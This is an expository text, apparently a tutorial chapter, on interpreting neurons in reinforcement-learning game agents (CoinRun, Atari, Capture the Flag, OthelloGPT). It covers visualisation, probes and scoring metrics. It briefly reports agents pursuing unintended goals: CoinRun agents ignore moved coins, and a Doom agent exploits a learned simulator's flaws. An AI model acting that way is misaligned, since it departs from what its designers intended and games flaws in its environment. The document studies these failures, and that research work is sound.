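They started with *jitter*, which shifts the image by a few pixels between steps so that the result cannot depend on exact pixel positions. Making the shifts larger or smaller did not help. Rotating and rescaling the image, as people who study photographs also do, made less sense here because CoinRun's screen is never rotated or rescaled. Next they noticed that the clouds had a lot of extreme colours, such as pure black, white and red, towards the middle, so they penalised large activations in the first layer. This shrank the extreme patch but did not make the picture clearer.

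They also tried other objectives. The *caricature* objective takes a reference image from the game and searches for an image whose activations point in the same direction but are stronger. Another objective maximised NMF directions instead of single channels. They retrained the network on more varied images, using randomly generated sprites instead of the game's fixed artwork and adding noise. They briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, but none of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

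They attribute this to CoinRun requiring very little visual skill. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels, and this shortcut works because the game shows only a narrow range of images. Gradient ascent searches all possible images, and outside the game's range the shortcut behaves unpredictably. This explanation fits the finding that attributions were concentrated on very few positions. It is harder to reconcile with the failure of the random sprites, which should have made at least some shortcuts useless. The researchers reply that simple shortcuts can still solve the modified game, which may be true, but they did not test it. They took the result to mean that, in the diversity hypothesis, diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

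### Mixed results on Atari

Such and colleagues had more success with the same method. Their Atari agents receive four greyscale frames at once, so the researchers optimised four frames together, with jitter and sometimes a penalty. In Seaquest agents, the images for first-layer neurons resembled edge detectors. Some images for the third layer contained recognisable styles of object, or objects that blinked between frames. In Pong, the images had vertical lines and small ball-like shapes, and in the road-crossing game Freeway, one neuron's image seemed to show the lanes.

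It is unclear how much evidence these pictures provide. For one third-layer neuron in Seaquest, the two methods support each other. The optimised image contained blinking objects, and the patch finder showed that the neuron responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to run out of oxygen. For another neuron in the same layer, the optimised image was unclear, and only the patch finder suggested that the neuron responds to the submarine nearing the surface. The researchers also tuned the penalties for the third-layer images by hand to make them look better. This is reasonable if the aim is to get ideas, but a clear picture may then result as much from the penalties as from the neuron.

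In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried to find images that maximise the outputs of an Atari agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. They used total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but the resulting images were still far from any real game state. They concluded that the agent's features were not complex enough to reconstruct a game screen.

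The two Atari studies conflict less than they seem to. Such and colleagues could not interpret the images for DQN outputs either. Their readable output image, which showed the submarine's position and the seabed, came from an agent trained with Rainbow, a more elaborate algorithm. So the method sometimes works in game agents, but nobody can yet predict when. It takes little effort to try, but an image that is just a cloud of colour shows only that the search failed. The CoinRun layer that produced such images turned out to have a coin direction and a buzzsaw direction.

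### Generated states

Rupprecht and colleagues then changed the space in which they searched. They recorded 10,000 frames of an agent's play and trained a second network, a *generator*, to compress each frame into 100 numbers and rebuild it from them. Once trained, the generator $g$ can turn any reasonable list $z$ of 100 numbers into something that looks like a frame of the game. Gradient ascent then changes those numbers in place of the pixels. Written for a unit's activation, the objective becomes

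$$z^* = \arg\max_z\, \big[a(g(z)) - \alpha R(z)\big],$$

where $R$ keeps $z$ close to the values that occurred during the generator's training. Noise and colour clouds are now mostly out of reach, because the generator rarely produces them.

Rupprecht and colleagues maximised or minimised the agent's outputs rather than the activations of inner neurons, but their results show how generated images can lead to a hypothesis. In Seaquest, they generated states in which the agent gave a high value to a particular action. Many of these states showed an almost empty oxygen meter. This would make sense for the action "up", since the submarine must surface, but it happened for all the other actions too. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

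A good generator must preserve whatever the agent relies on. An ordinary one tends to lose the ball in Pong, because the ball's few pixels barely affect the overall accuracy of the picture. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to pixels that strongly influenced the agent, and also trained the generator to make the agent respond to a rebuilt frame as it did to the original. To check this, they let agents play while receiving only rebuilt frames and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

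| Game | Real frames | Ordinary generator | Improved generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q\*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

In Pong and Atlantis, the improved generator preserved everything the agent needed. In Q\*bert, the agent lost half its score when playing from the rebuilt frames, so they must have lacked something important. This generator could never produce a proper picture for a unit that detects what is missing. The agent's score on rebuilt frames is a useful check for anyone applying the method, and a bad score should rule a generator out.

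Other generators have made cruder mistakes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a generated Ms. Pac-Man state that was supposed to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing from it. *StatePlay* (2026) points out that generators that produce whole sequences can also break the rules of the game even when every frame looks plausible. Optimisation tends to find such flaws. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent trained inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. A search for images that excite a unit could exploit a generator's flaws in the same way.

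Even a generator that works perfectly also learns from the agent's play which things appear together. If every coin in its training frames is near a long wall, it will generate coins with walls, and the images for a unit that detects walls will be full of coins. Noise-based images don't have this problem. The generator makes images more realistic, but it also makes it somewhat harder to separate the trigger from its usual surroundings, which is also the main weakness of dataset examples. Still, generated states are not just copies of training frames. In a driving simulator, they differed from the closest training frame in about a quarter of their pixels on average.

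### Sequences for agents with memory

In an agent with memory, which the 2020 CoinRun network lacked, a neuron's activation also depends on what happened earlier. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues add, in slides presented by Lee Sharkey (*Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*), that an agent may use the game itself as a memory. For instance, it might move to a certain place and later act on the fact that it is there. Gradients cannot pass through an ordinary game program, and a sequence of unrealistic images would destroy whatever the agent had stored in its surroundings.

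The researchers solved this by training a generator that produces whole sequences of CoinRun play, with the agent choosing the actions. Gradients can pass through both the agent and the simulated game, so the researchers could search for sequences with a high or low value estimate, a rising or falling estimate, or particular actions. They also maximised and minimised the activation of a single neuron in the agent's memory.

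*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft apparently from the same project, reports that most of these memory neurons remained hard to interpret. Directions that combine several neurons looked more meaningful, but this is only a lead, because the draft has a placeholder where it should name what they represent. The simulation was also limited, because the researchers had switched off the game's backgrounds to make the game easier to learn, and because play sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. Newer generators may do better, since *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) reports better image quality and control in CoinRun when a generator learns from a trained agent's play. However, such a generator will still learn which objects usually appear together.

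### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

Researchers still commonly look at the inputs that activate a unit strongly and write down what those inputs share. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes this as the way earlier work named features. Programs can also do this, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists several for image models, including one that can edit or generate images before producing a description. A label such as "coin" is too short to test, whoever wrote it. We should expand it to state what should activate the unit, what should not, and where on the screen this applies.

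For the coin direction, the result might look like this:

- **Fires:** wherever the receptive field contains a whole coin, with or without a wall beside it.
- **Stays silent:** at long walls without a coin, at boxes, and at background shapes.
- **Where:** everywhere except the top left corner, where the activation depends on the velocity square. This includes the left half of the screen, if someone puts a coin there, because all neurons in a channel share the same weights.

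The false coin was a background shape, so the part of the hypothesis that says the unit "stays silent at background shapes" is already false. We could weaken it to "rarely fires at background shapes", but then we should say how rarely. Before looking at the test observations, we also need to decide how large an activation counts as firing. Otherwise we could easily pick the threshold that makes the hypothesis look best.

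Predicting an order is sometimes easier than predicting a threshold. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent for Crafter, a simple survival game in which the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They edited game states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, and predicted that the value estimate would be highest when both were present. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe, because a diamond might raise the estimate there even if the agent had no pickaxe yet. The prediction held in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if the four estimates were in random order.

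Their experiment concerns the value function, but the format works equally well for a neuron. For example, a CoinRun state with a coin beside a long wall can be edited to give three more versions, one without the coin, one without the wall and one with neither. If the unit detects coins, both versions with a coin should activate it more than both versions without. A random order would meet this condition one time in six. If the unit detects walls, the two versions with a wall should activate it most, so the same four images can support one hypothesis and count against the other.

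Another way to test whether a hypothesis is clear enough is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the images. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) automates this for an image generator. A language model writes an explanation of strongly activating images, and then the same model judges individual images using only that explanation. If it cannot pick out the strongly activating images, the explanation is wrong or too vague.

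"Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" would be a poor hypothesis here. CoinRun is full of platforms, so almost any patch that excites the unit will seem to fit, and it's unclear whether a platform without a buzzsaw should excite the unit. Two separate hypotheses would be better. If the unit detects buzzsaws, it should not fire at platforms without them, and if it detects some part of a platform, it should fire just as strongly after we delete the buzzsaw from the image.

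## Why some visualised features stay ambiguous

The label "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is vague because the pictures it is based on are misleading. One of the CoinRun researchers later pointed out that every dataset example for this direction contains a buzzsaw, but that during play the direction is often active on platforms without one. Pictures of what activates a unit can mislead in several other ways, and each needs a different test.

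### Only the extremes are visible

Dataset examples come from the top of the ranking, so something that adds only a little to the activation can appear in all of them. Suppose that a unit's activation is 2.0 if its receptive field contains a platform, plus 0.5 if it contains a buzzsaw. We collect 10,000 patches from play:

| Patch contains | Number of patches | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and buzzsaw | 100 | 2.5 |
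| Platform only | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Buzzsaw only | 100 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 8,800 | 0 |

The twenty strongest examples all come from the first row, and each shows a buzzsaw and a platform. The platform supplies 80% of the activation in each of these examples, and about 96% of the unit's total activation over all the patches. But because platforms are everywhere in CoinRun, anyone looking at the examples would probably call the unit a buzzsaw detector.

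We can spot this problem by looking further down the ranking. In this case, the next thousand patches contain no buzzsaws. We can settle it by editing a top example. Deleting the buzzsaw lowers the activation from 2.5 to 2.0, while deleting the platform instead lowers it to 0.5.

People have the same difficulty predicting how units in image classifiers will respond. In the study of scale by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who had seen real example images picked the more strongly activating of two new images about 80% of the time. Those new images were the most extreme in the whole dataset. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were optimised images. This harder test would have been unfair if the strongest activations formed a separate group, but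 the researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly. So the participants had learned something about each unit's strongest responses but much less about its ordinary behavior.

Some automatic labelling methods try to cover more of a neuron's activation range. *Beyond Top Activations* describes two. One divides the activations into five ranges and explains each separately, and the other explains a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. A weighted sum would suit the unit in the table, which could be written as 2.0 × platform + 0.5 × buzzsaw.

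### Things that always appear together

If two things always appear together, like the coin and the long wall at the end of an ordinary CoinRun level, looking at lower-ranked examples does not show which one a unit responds to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes more generally that such examples give correlational explanations of a unit's activation, not causal ones. Researchers can spot this problem from the game's rules rather than the images, and fix it by changing the game so that the two things appear separately.

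In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whole agents rather than individual neurons. They trained agents on Procgen's CoinRun, then moved the coin to a random place in the level. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent can run into the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just mean the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

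Langosco and colleagues also looked at the value function. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The value function seems to have learned to associate the wall with high value, while the policy learned to move right. A unit that detects the wall could therefore strongly affect the value estimate but have little effect on the agent's moves.

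Training on more varied levels reduces this confusion. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level would seek coins anywhere. This helps someone about to train an agent, but it doesn't tell us what a unit in an existing agent detects, because retraining produces a different network.

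### A coin direction in an agent that ignores coins

The 2020 network has a coin direction, but when Langosco's team ran it on levels with moved coins, it ignored the coins just as their own agents did.

These findings are compatible because a network can detect coins without its policy pursuing them. During training, a coin in view always meant that the level was nearly over, so detecting coins helps the network estimate value accurately, even if the policy only runs right and jumps over obstacles.

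When the team repeated the visualisation with the coins moved, no direction detected coins independently of their surroundings. Several directions had many coins in their examples, sometimes alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground, but the coin itself generally no longer received positive value attribution. The team considered these results somewhat inconclusive. The CoinRun researcher who commented on the buzzsaw direction raised three problems with how the team had measured the coin direction.

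1. The 2020 network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the modified levels came from the Procgen version, without the velocity squares. The network was therefore seeing unfamiliar images even apart from the moved coin.
2. The team used the modified levels both to find the directions and to compute the attributions. The coin direction might still have received some attribution, but too little for NMF to select it. Finding the directions in ordinary levels and then computing their attributions in the modified ones would show whether this had happened.
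3. A lower attribution could mean that the direction was less active, or that the value estimate depended on it less. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.

The third problem follows from how integrated gradients works, since the attribution to an activation is the activation times an average slope. Suppose that a coin beside a wall gives an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.01, for an attribution of 0.02. If the attribution falls to 0.005 once the coin is moved, the activation may have dropped to 0.5, or the slope to 0.0025. In the first case the unit partly detects the wall. In the second it detects coins perfectly well, but later layers mostly ignore it when there's no wall. Recording the activation separately would tell us which. (The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall, which fits either explanation.)

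Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all. They trained two helper networks to determine, at each step, whether an expert should take over from the agent in levels with moved coins. The helper that received the screen image switched to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer switched 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges.

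I think their conclusion is too strong. Many of the coins in the helpers' training levels were on ledges, so asking near ledges worked very well, and the second helper had little need for information about coins, even if it was available. The study also doesn't cover earlier layers, where the 2020 network has its coin direction. The results are reasonable evidence that the coin had little influence near the agent's output, as we would expect from an agent that ignores coins.

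### One channel with several meanings

Even when we can separate everything in the game, one channel may have more than one meaning, in which case it is a mistake to give the whole channel one label. For example, the 2020 network's coin direction also responds to the velocity square. The first dense layer has separate weights for each position, so the network can still treat activity in the corner as speed and activity elsewhere as a coin.

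A channel whose response depends on screen position tends to have a cluster of strong activations in one part of the screen, where the patches look different from the rest. We can test for this dependence by measuring the response in each region separately, or by painting the same object in several places.

Some agents seem to confuse positions. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a maze game with keys and chests, in which collected keys appear in the top right corner of the screen. The agents sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those keys instead of opening the remaining chests. A channel that detects keys would explain this if later layers treated its activity the same way in the maze and in the corner, but the researchers did not look for one.

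A unit can also respond to several unrelated things at the same position. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls such neurons *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the current form of the hypothesis is that a network represents $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, where $m \gg d$.

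Two neurons are enough to represent three kinds of object:

| Object present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 |
| Enemy | 1 | 1 |

With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two activations, the next layer can recover all three:

$$\text{coin} = \max(0,\, a_1 - a_2), \quad \text{buzzsaw} = \max(0,\, a_2 - a_1), \quad \text{enemy} = \max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 - 1).$$

An enemy, for example, gives 0, 0 and 1. The code fails only if a coin and a buzzsaw appear at the same position, because their activations add up to (1, 1), which the next layer decodes as an enemy. If that almost never happens, the network loses very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation for superposition, that most potential collisions never occur when only a few features are active at once.

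The dataset examples for neuron 1 would mix coins and enemies. NMF with two directions wouldn't help, because it would return the two neurons and represent an enemy as a coin plus a buzzsaw. Separating coins from enemies requires the direction (1, −1), which NMF can't produce because it doesn't allow negative weights.

Polysemantic units tend to have top examples that fall into separate groups with nothing in common, whereas the platform unit's top examples all contained the same two things. Testing a unit on each suspected trigger separately shows whether it responds to both. Even if it does, the network may still distinguish the triggers using other neurons.

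It is unclear how common superposition is in game agents. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning in the same layer, so finding one readable unit is little evidence that its neighbours are readable. CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, and layer 2b has 32 channels, so features should have little need to share channels. But polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights led to polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumbered features.

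### Shortcuts that match no object

A unit may respond to something we have no word for. The crouching character that activated the 2020 network's buzzsaw detector looks nothing like a buzzsaw to a person, but the two may share the few pixels that the detector relies on. The dataset examples would still show whole buzzsaws, so we would name the unit after them.

A neuron that seems to detect buzzsaws may actually respond to only a few of their pixels. Two signs of this are activations on things that don't look like buzzsaws and attributions concentrated on very few positions. We can cover or recolour one part of the buzzsaw at a time to find out which pixels matter. The label "buzzsaw" may remain useful for predicting the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels, but it will fail if the artwork changes.

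Sometimes the shortcut is just a colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. We might well have labelled a unit in this agent "diagonal line" when it was responding only to yellow.

People are poor at guessing which part of an image a unit depends on. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants an image that strongly activated a unit in a classifier, and two copies of it, each with a square covering a different area. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

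| Images shown as a guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Other kinds, including real images | 66–67% |

Always picking the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%, so the guide images added little to an obvious guess. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants. The fixed-size squares couldn't isolate small details, so the test may understate what people can learn from the images. For a game agent, though, a program can cover each part of a neuron's receptive field in turn and record the activation, so there's no need to guess.

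### What a picture of the peak leaves out

So far we have mostly asked whether a unit fires. How strongly it fires can matter too. Let $s$ be the agent's speed as a fraction of full speed, and compare two units:

$$f_1(s) = s, \qquad f_2(s) = \max(0,\, 10s - 9).$$

Two neurons could both output 1 at full speed and 0 at rest, so the examples that activate them most strongly would show the same white velocity square. At 80% of full speed, though, the first outputs 0.8 because it measures speed, while the second outputs 0 because it only detects running at nearly full speed.

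Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. For any unit that a neural network could implement, there is another with the same highest and lowest activations, produced by the same inputs, but very different behavior in between. From these extremes alone, we can't be certain even whether a new input's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. This remains true if we know that the unit's response only ever rises, as it does with speed here. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that such guesses are usually wrong, but better pictures of the extremes can't make them reliable by themselves.

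If a unit's activations spread over a wide range instead of clustering near zero and one high value, the strength of the activation may well carry information. An agent for the Procgen game Heist appears to encode information this way. We can test for this directly by changing the suspected quantity in small steps and plotting the unit's response. For a velocity unit, we could repaint the square that shows velocity in twenty shades of grey, keeping the rest of the image fixed.

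A feature may also represent something that is not on the screen. It may represent an earlier event, if the agent has memory, or something in the future, like the plans that researchers have found in Sokoban agents. The dataset examples for such a feature may seem to have nothing in common, or may share some irrelevant object, like the background objects in the CoinRun network trained on 100 levels.

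To check for this, we can replay the moments before and after each strong activation and plot the activations against the time until an event such as reaching the coin. Editing one frame may not be enough to test the result. For a unit that depends on memory, we need to show the agent different histories that end in the same image.

### How far the warnings from image models apply

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that optimised images can be unrelated to what a unit normally does. They added a few neurons to Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs. These neurons detected whether the input was a photograph or an optimised image, and changed a unit's behaviour accordingly. The unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

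Nobody suspects a trick like this in the CoinRun network, so the check Geirhos and colleagues ran on the unmodified classifier is more relevant here. Each last-layer unit stands for a known class, so they could compare the activations from its optimised image with those from photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, these activations differed about as much as those from photographs of unrelated classes. The network therefore seems to process the optimised image largely differently from the photographs, even though both activate the same unit. They recommend using such images for exploration rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods.

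Newer methods address parts of the problem. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches optimised images more closely to the statistics of real ones, and reports that people find the results easier to understand. Clearer images help with forming hypotheses, but a recognisable image can still show something that merely accompanies the trigger. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a check that images matching a proposed description strongly activate the neuron. Its descriptions passed about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. However, the description "buzzsaw on a platform" would pass this check for the platform unit, because those images activate it most.

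All of these experiments used image models, so the percentages may not carry over to game agents. The mathematical argument still holds because it applies to any function. The problem also affects dataset examples as well as optimised images. A game has far fewer kinds of object than a collection of photographs, which should make it easier to guess what a unit responds to, but the same objects appear together more consistently, so a wrong guess can fit every example. The 2021 study also averaged each channel over the whole image, which in CoinRun would mix a channel's response to the coins with its response to the velocity square.

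In the CoinRun network, the warnings hardly matter for optimised images, which look like clouds of colour and would mislead nobody. They matter more for generated game frames, which look convincing. The comparison that Geirhos and colleagues made would also work for these frames. If a generated frame activates a supposed coin unit, it should also produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those from real frames with coins. A frame that fails this test may have activated the unit through a pathway that is never active in ordinary play.

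## Testing what triggers the unit

A correct hypothesis about what triggers a unit should also hold for observations that nobody has looked at yet. The easiest way to check this is to let the agent play, have the game program label what each image contains, and count how often the unit's firing matches the labels. This can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but when several things always appear together, finding out which of them triggers the unit still requires edited levels.

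### Labels from the game engine

For a convolutional channel, labeling patches is better than labeling whole observations. A script can check whether each neuron's receptive field contains a whole coin. If we instead took the channel's highest activation anywhere in the image, the CoinRun coin channel would seem to give a false positive whenever the agent ran at full speed, because the white velocity square also activates it.

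The labels should also describe what the image shows, which may differ from what the program has recorded. In one of the 2020 agent's deaths, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it until it was too late to avoid. The program would still list a buzzsaw at that spot, so if a buzzsaw unit stayed inactive, we would wrongly conclude that it had failed to detect the buzzsaw.

Suppose we label 10,000 patches, of which 200 contain a coin, and count the unit as firing when its activation is above 1. (These numbers are invented.)

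| | Coin in patch | No coin in patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 180 | 120 |
| Unit is silent | 20 | 9,680 |

*Precision* is the share of the unit's firings that occur on patches with a coin, here 180 / 300 = 60%. *Recall* is the share of patches with a coin that make the unit fire, 180 / 200 = 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of patches without a coin that make it fire, 120 / 9,800 = 1.2%. The unit's overall accuracy is 98.6%, but a unit that never fired would score 98%, because only 2% of the patches contain a coin.

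All of these numbers depend on the threshold. To cover the unit's whole range, we repeat the count at many thresholds:

| Fires if activation is above | Coins detected (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 | 180 | 120 | 90% | 1.2% | 60% |
| 0 | 196 | 980 | 98% | 10% | 17% |

The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a random patch with a coin activates the unit more than a random patch without one, counting ties as half. A unit unrelated to coins gets about 0.5, and a perfect coin detector gets 1. Joining the three points above with straight lines gives an area of about 0.98.

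That score is misleadingly high, because the unit is wrong five out of six times that it fires at all. Coinless patches are so common that even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than there are coins. The area under the *precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) reflects these false alarms. Weighting each precision by the recall gained at that threshold gives an estimated AUPRC of about 0.71.

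### Scores for rare features

Most features that interest us in a game are rare in this sense, so the choice of score matters. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores on units in image and language models. They started with a description that fitted a unit well. They then either randomly deleted half of the labels that marked the described thing as present, which makes the description too narrow, or doubled the number of those labels by adding false ones, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases.

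Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, the F1 score and *intersection over union*. Intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity, is the number of cases where the unit fires and the feature is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. In the coin example it is 180 / 320, or 56%.

AUC detected the added labels for only 59% of units, and accuracy detected the deleted ones for only 24%. Precision misses descriptions that are too broad, and recall misses those that are too narrow. If a unit fires at all pets, the description "animal" has perfect precision, and "dog" has perfect recall. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit.) Most scores detected the added labels when the feature was present in more than a tenth of the inputs, so the failures come mainly from the rarity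 of the feature.

They also tested the common shortcut of scoring a unit on a sample where half the inputs are those that activate it most and the other half are random. On this sample, correlation failed the test it had passed on an ordinary sample. Scoring a coin unit on its top dataset examples plus some random frames will cause the same problem.

For a game agent, it seems best to report both precision and recall at a threshold chosen in advance, along with AUPRC across all thresholds. Correlation is useful when the hypothesis is about a quantity such as speed. On units whose true function was known, correlation also ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones better than any other score did.

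### Capture the Flag: probes and single neurons

The best-known use of game labels on a reinforcement learning agent is in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). DeepMind trained the agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base on randomly generated maps. Each agent sees only the screen from its own point of view, so it needs memory to keep track of the rest of the game.

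The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each one at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 binary facts. The game engine supplied the answers for 4.5 million situations. They then trained a *probe* for each fact, a simple classifier that reads the fact from the agent's memory. With $h_i$ for the activations of the memory neurons, the probe computes

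$$P(\text{fact is true}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i h_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. The agent's own network stays fixed.

The probes could detect many facts. For "both flags are stray", meaning both lie on the ground away from their bases, the AUC was 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by playing against copies of itself. This situation is presumably rare, so a probe with a 91% AUC could still produce many false alarms. The comparison between the two agents is more informative than the 91% alone. The researchers also ran the probes on an untrained network, which is a good control because even random weights preserve some information about the screen.

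A successful probe shows that the information is somewhere in the layer, but there may be no neuron for it. Suppose that a fact is true when neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2:

| Teammate has the flag? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | 5 | 4 |
| No | 1 | 2 |
| No | 4 | 5 |

A probe with weights 1 and −1 is right every time, while a threshold on either neuron alone is right at most three times out of four.

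Jaderberg and colleagues used a separate test to find single neurons. They recorded 100 games against scripted opponents, a total of 450,000 time steps. An algorithm then chose the one neuron and threshold that best separated the steps where a fact was true from those where it was false. They called the neuron distinctly selective if this rule was right more than 97% of the time. They found four such neurons in their main agent and two in the agent trained against itself.

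One of the four neurons was reportedly active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. An accuracy of 97% is weak support for "if and only if", since a neuron that never fired would be 97% accurate for any fact that is true 3% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the selective neurons' activations separately for each situation, which is better evidence.

After 45,000 training games, the information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. A search for a flag neuron in the earlier agent would have failed even though a probe would have succeeded, so failing to find a neuron for a fact is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't represent that fact. The result also doesn't show that longer training always produces such neurons, since only a handful of the 200 facts ended up with one.

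We should also check what triggers these neurons. One neuron encoded whether an opponent was holding a flag, and the researchers measured which pixels its activation was most sensitive to. At first these pixels were on the opponent with the flag, and two steps later they were on both opponents. After the agent's team stopped the carrier and recovered the flag, the neuron was most sensitive to the on-screen information panel, which displays the flag's status. The label fits the neuron well, but the neuron apparently gets some of its input from a status icon. If someone hid the panel, the neuron might stay active after the flag had been returned.

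### How the wording of a label affects a probe

A probe can also fail because the label is worded badly. OthelloGPT is a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In early studies, linear probes trained to read whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. More flexible probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%, so the network seemed at the time to store the board in some complicated way.

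Later researchers changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and the linear probes became more than 99% accurate. Because the players alternate, turning "mine" into "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot make that switch. It also makes sense to try labels relative to the character in a game agent, such as "coin two tiles ahead", before concluding that the information is missing.

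### Rules for OthelloGPT neurons

A label such as "coin" names one thing, but some neurons may respond to a combination of facts. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such combinations automatically. OthelloGPT is only a comparison case because it was not trained with reinforcement learning. It was trained on records of random legal games to predict which moves are legal, not to win. It is a useful comparison because the rules for legal moves are known exactly. A player may place a disc on an empty square if doing so traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own.

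The researchers described each position by 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, yours or empty, which square the last move used, and which discs it flipped. For each neuron they then trained a *decision tree*, which predicts the neuron's activation by checking a series of these facts. The trees had depth 4, so each prediction used at most four facts. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games, after finding in a trial that more games barely helped.

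To measure how well a tree predicts a neuron, they used

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \hat a_n)^2}{\sum_n (a_n - \bar a)^2},$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation in position $n$, $\hat a_n$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average activation. A tree that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees with an $R^2$ above 0.7.

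Each route through the tree that ends in a high prediction is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the neuron's rule joins these lists by OR. One list might be "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. Linear regression on the same facts predicted the neurons less well. This makes sense because a weighted sum rises partway when only two of the three conditions hold, while a neuron that follows the rule should stay inactive.

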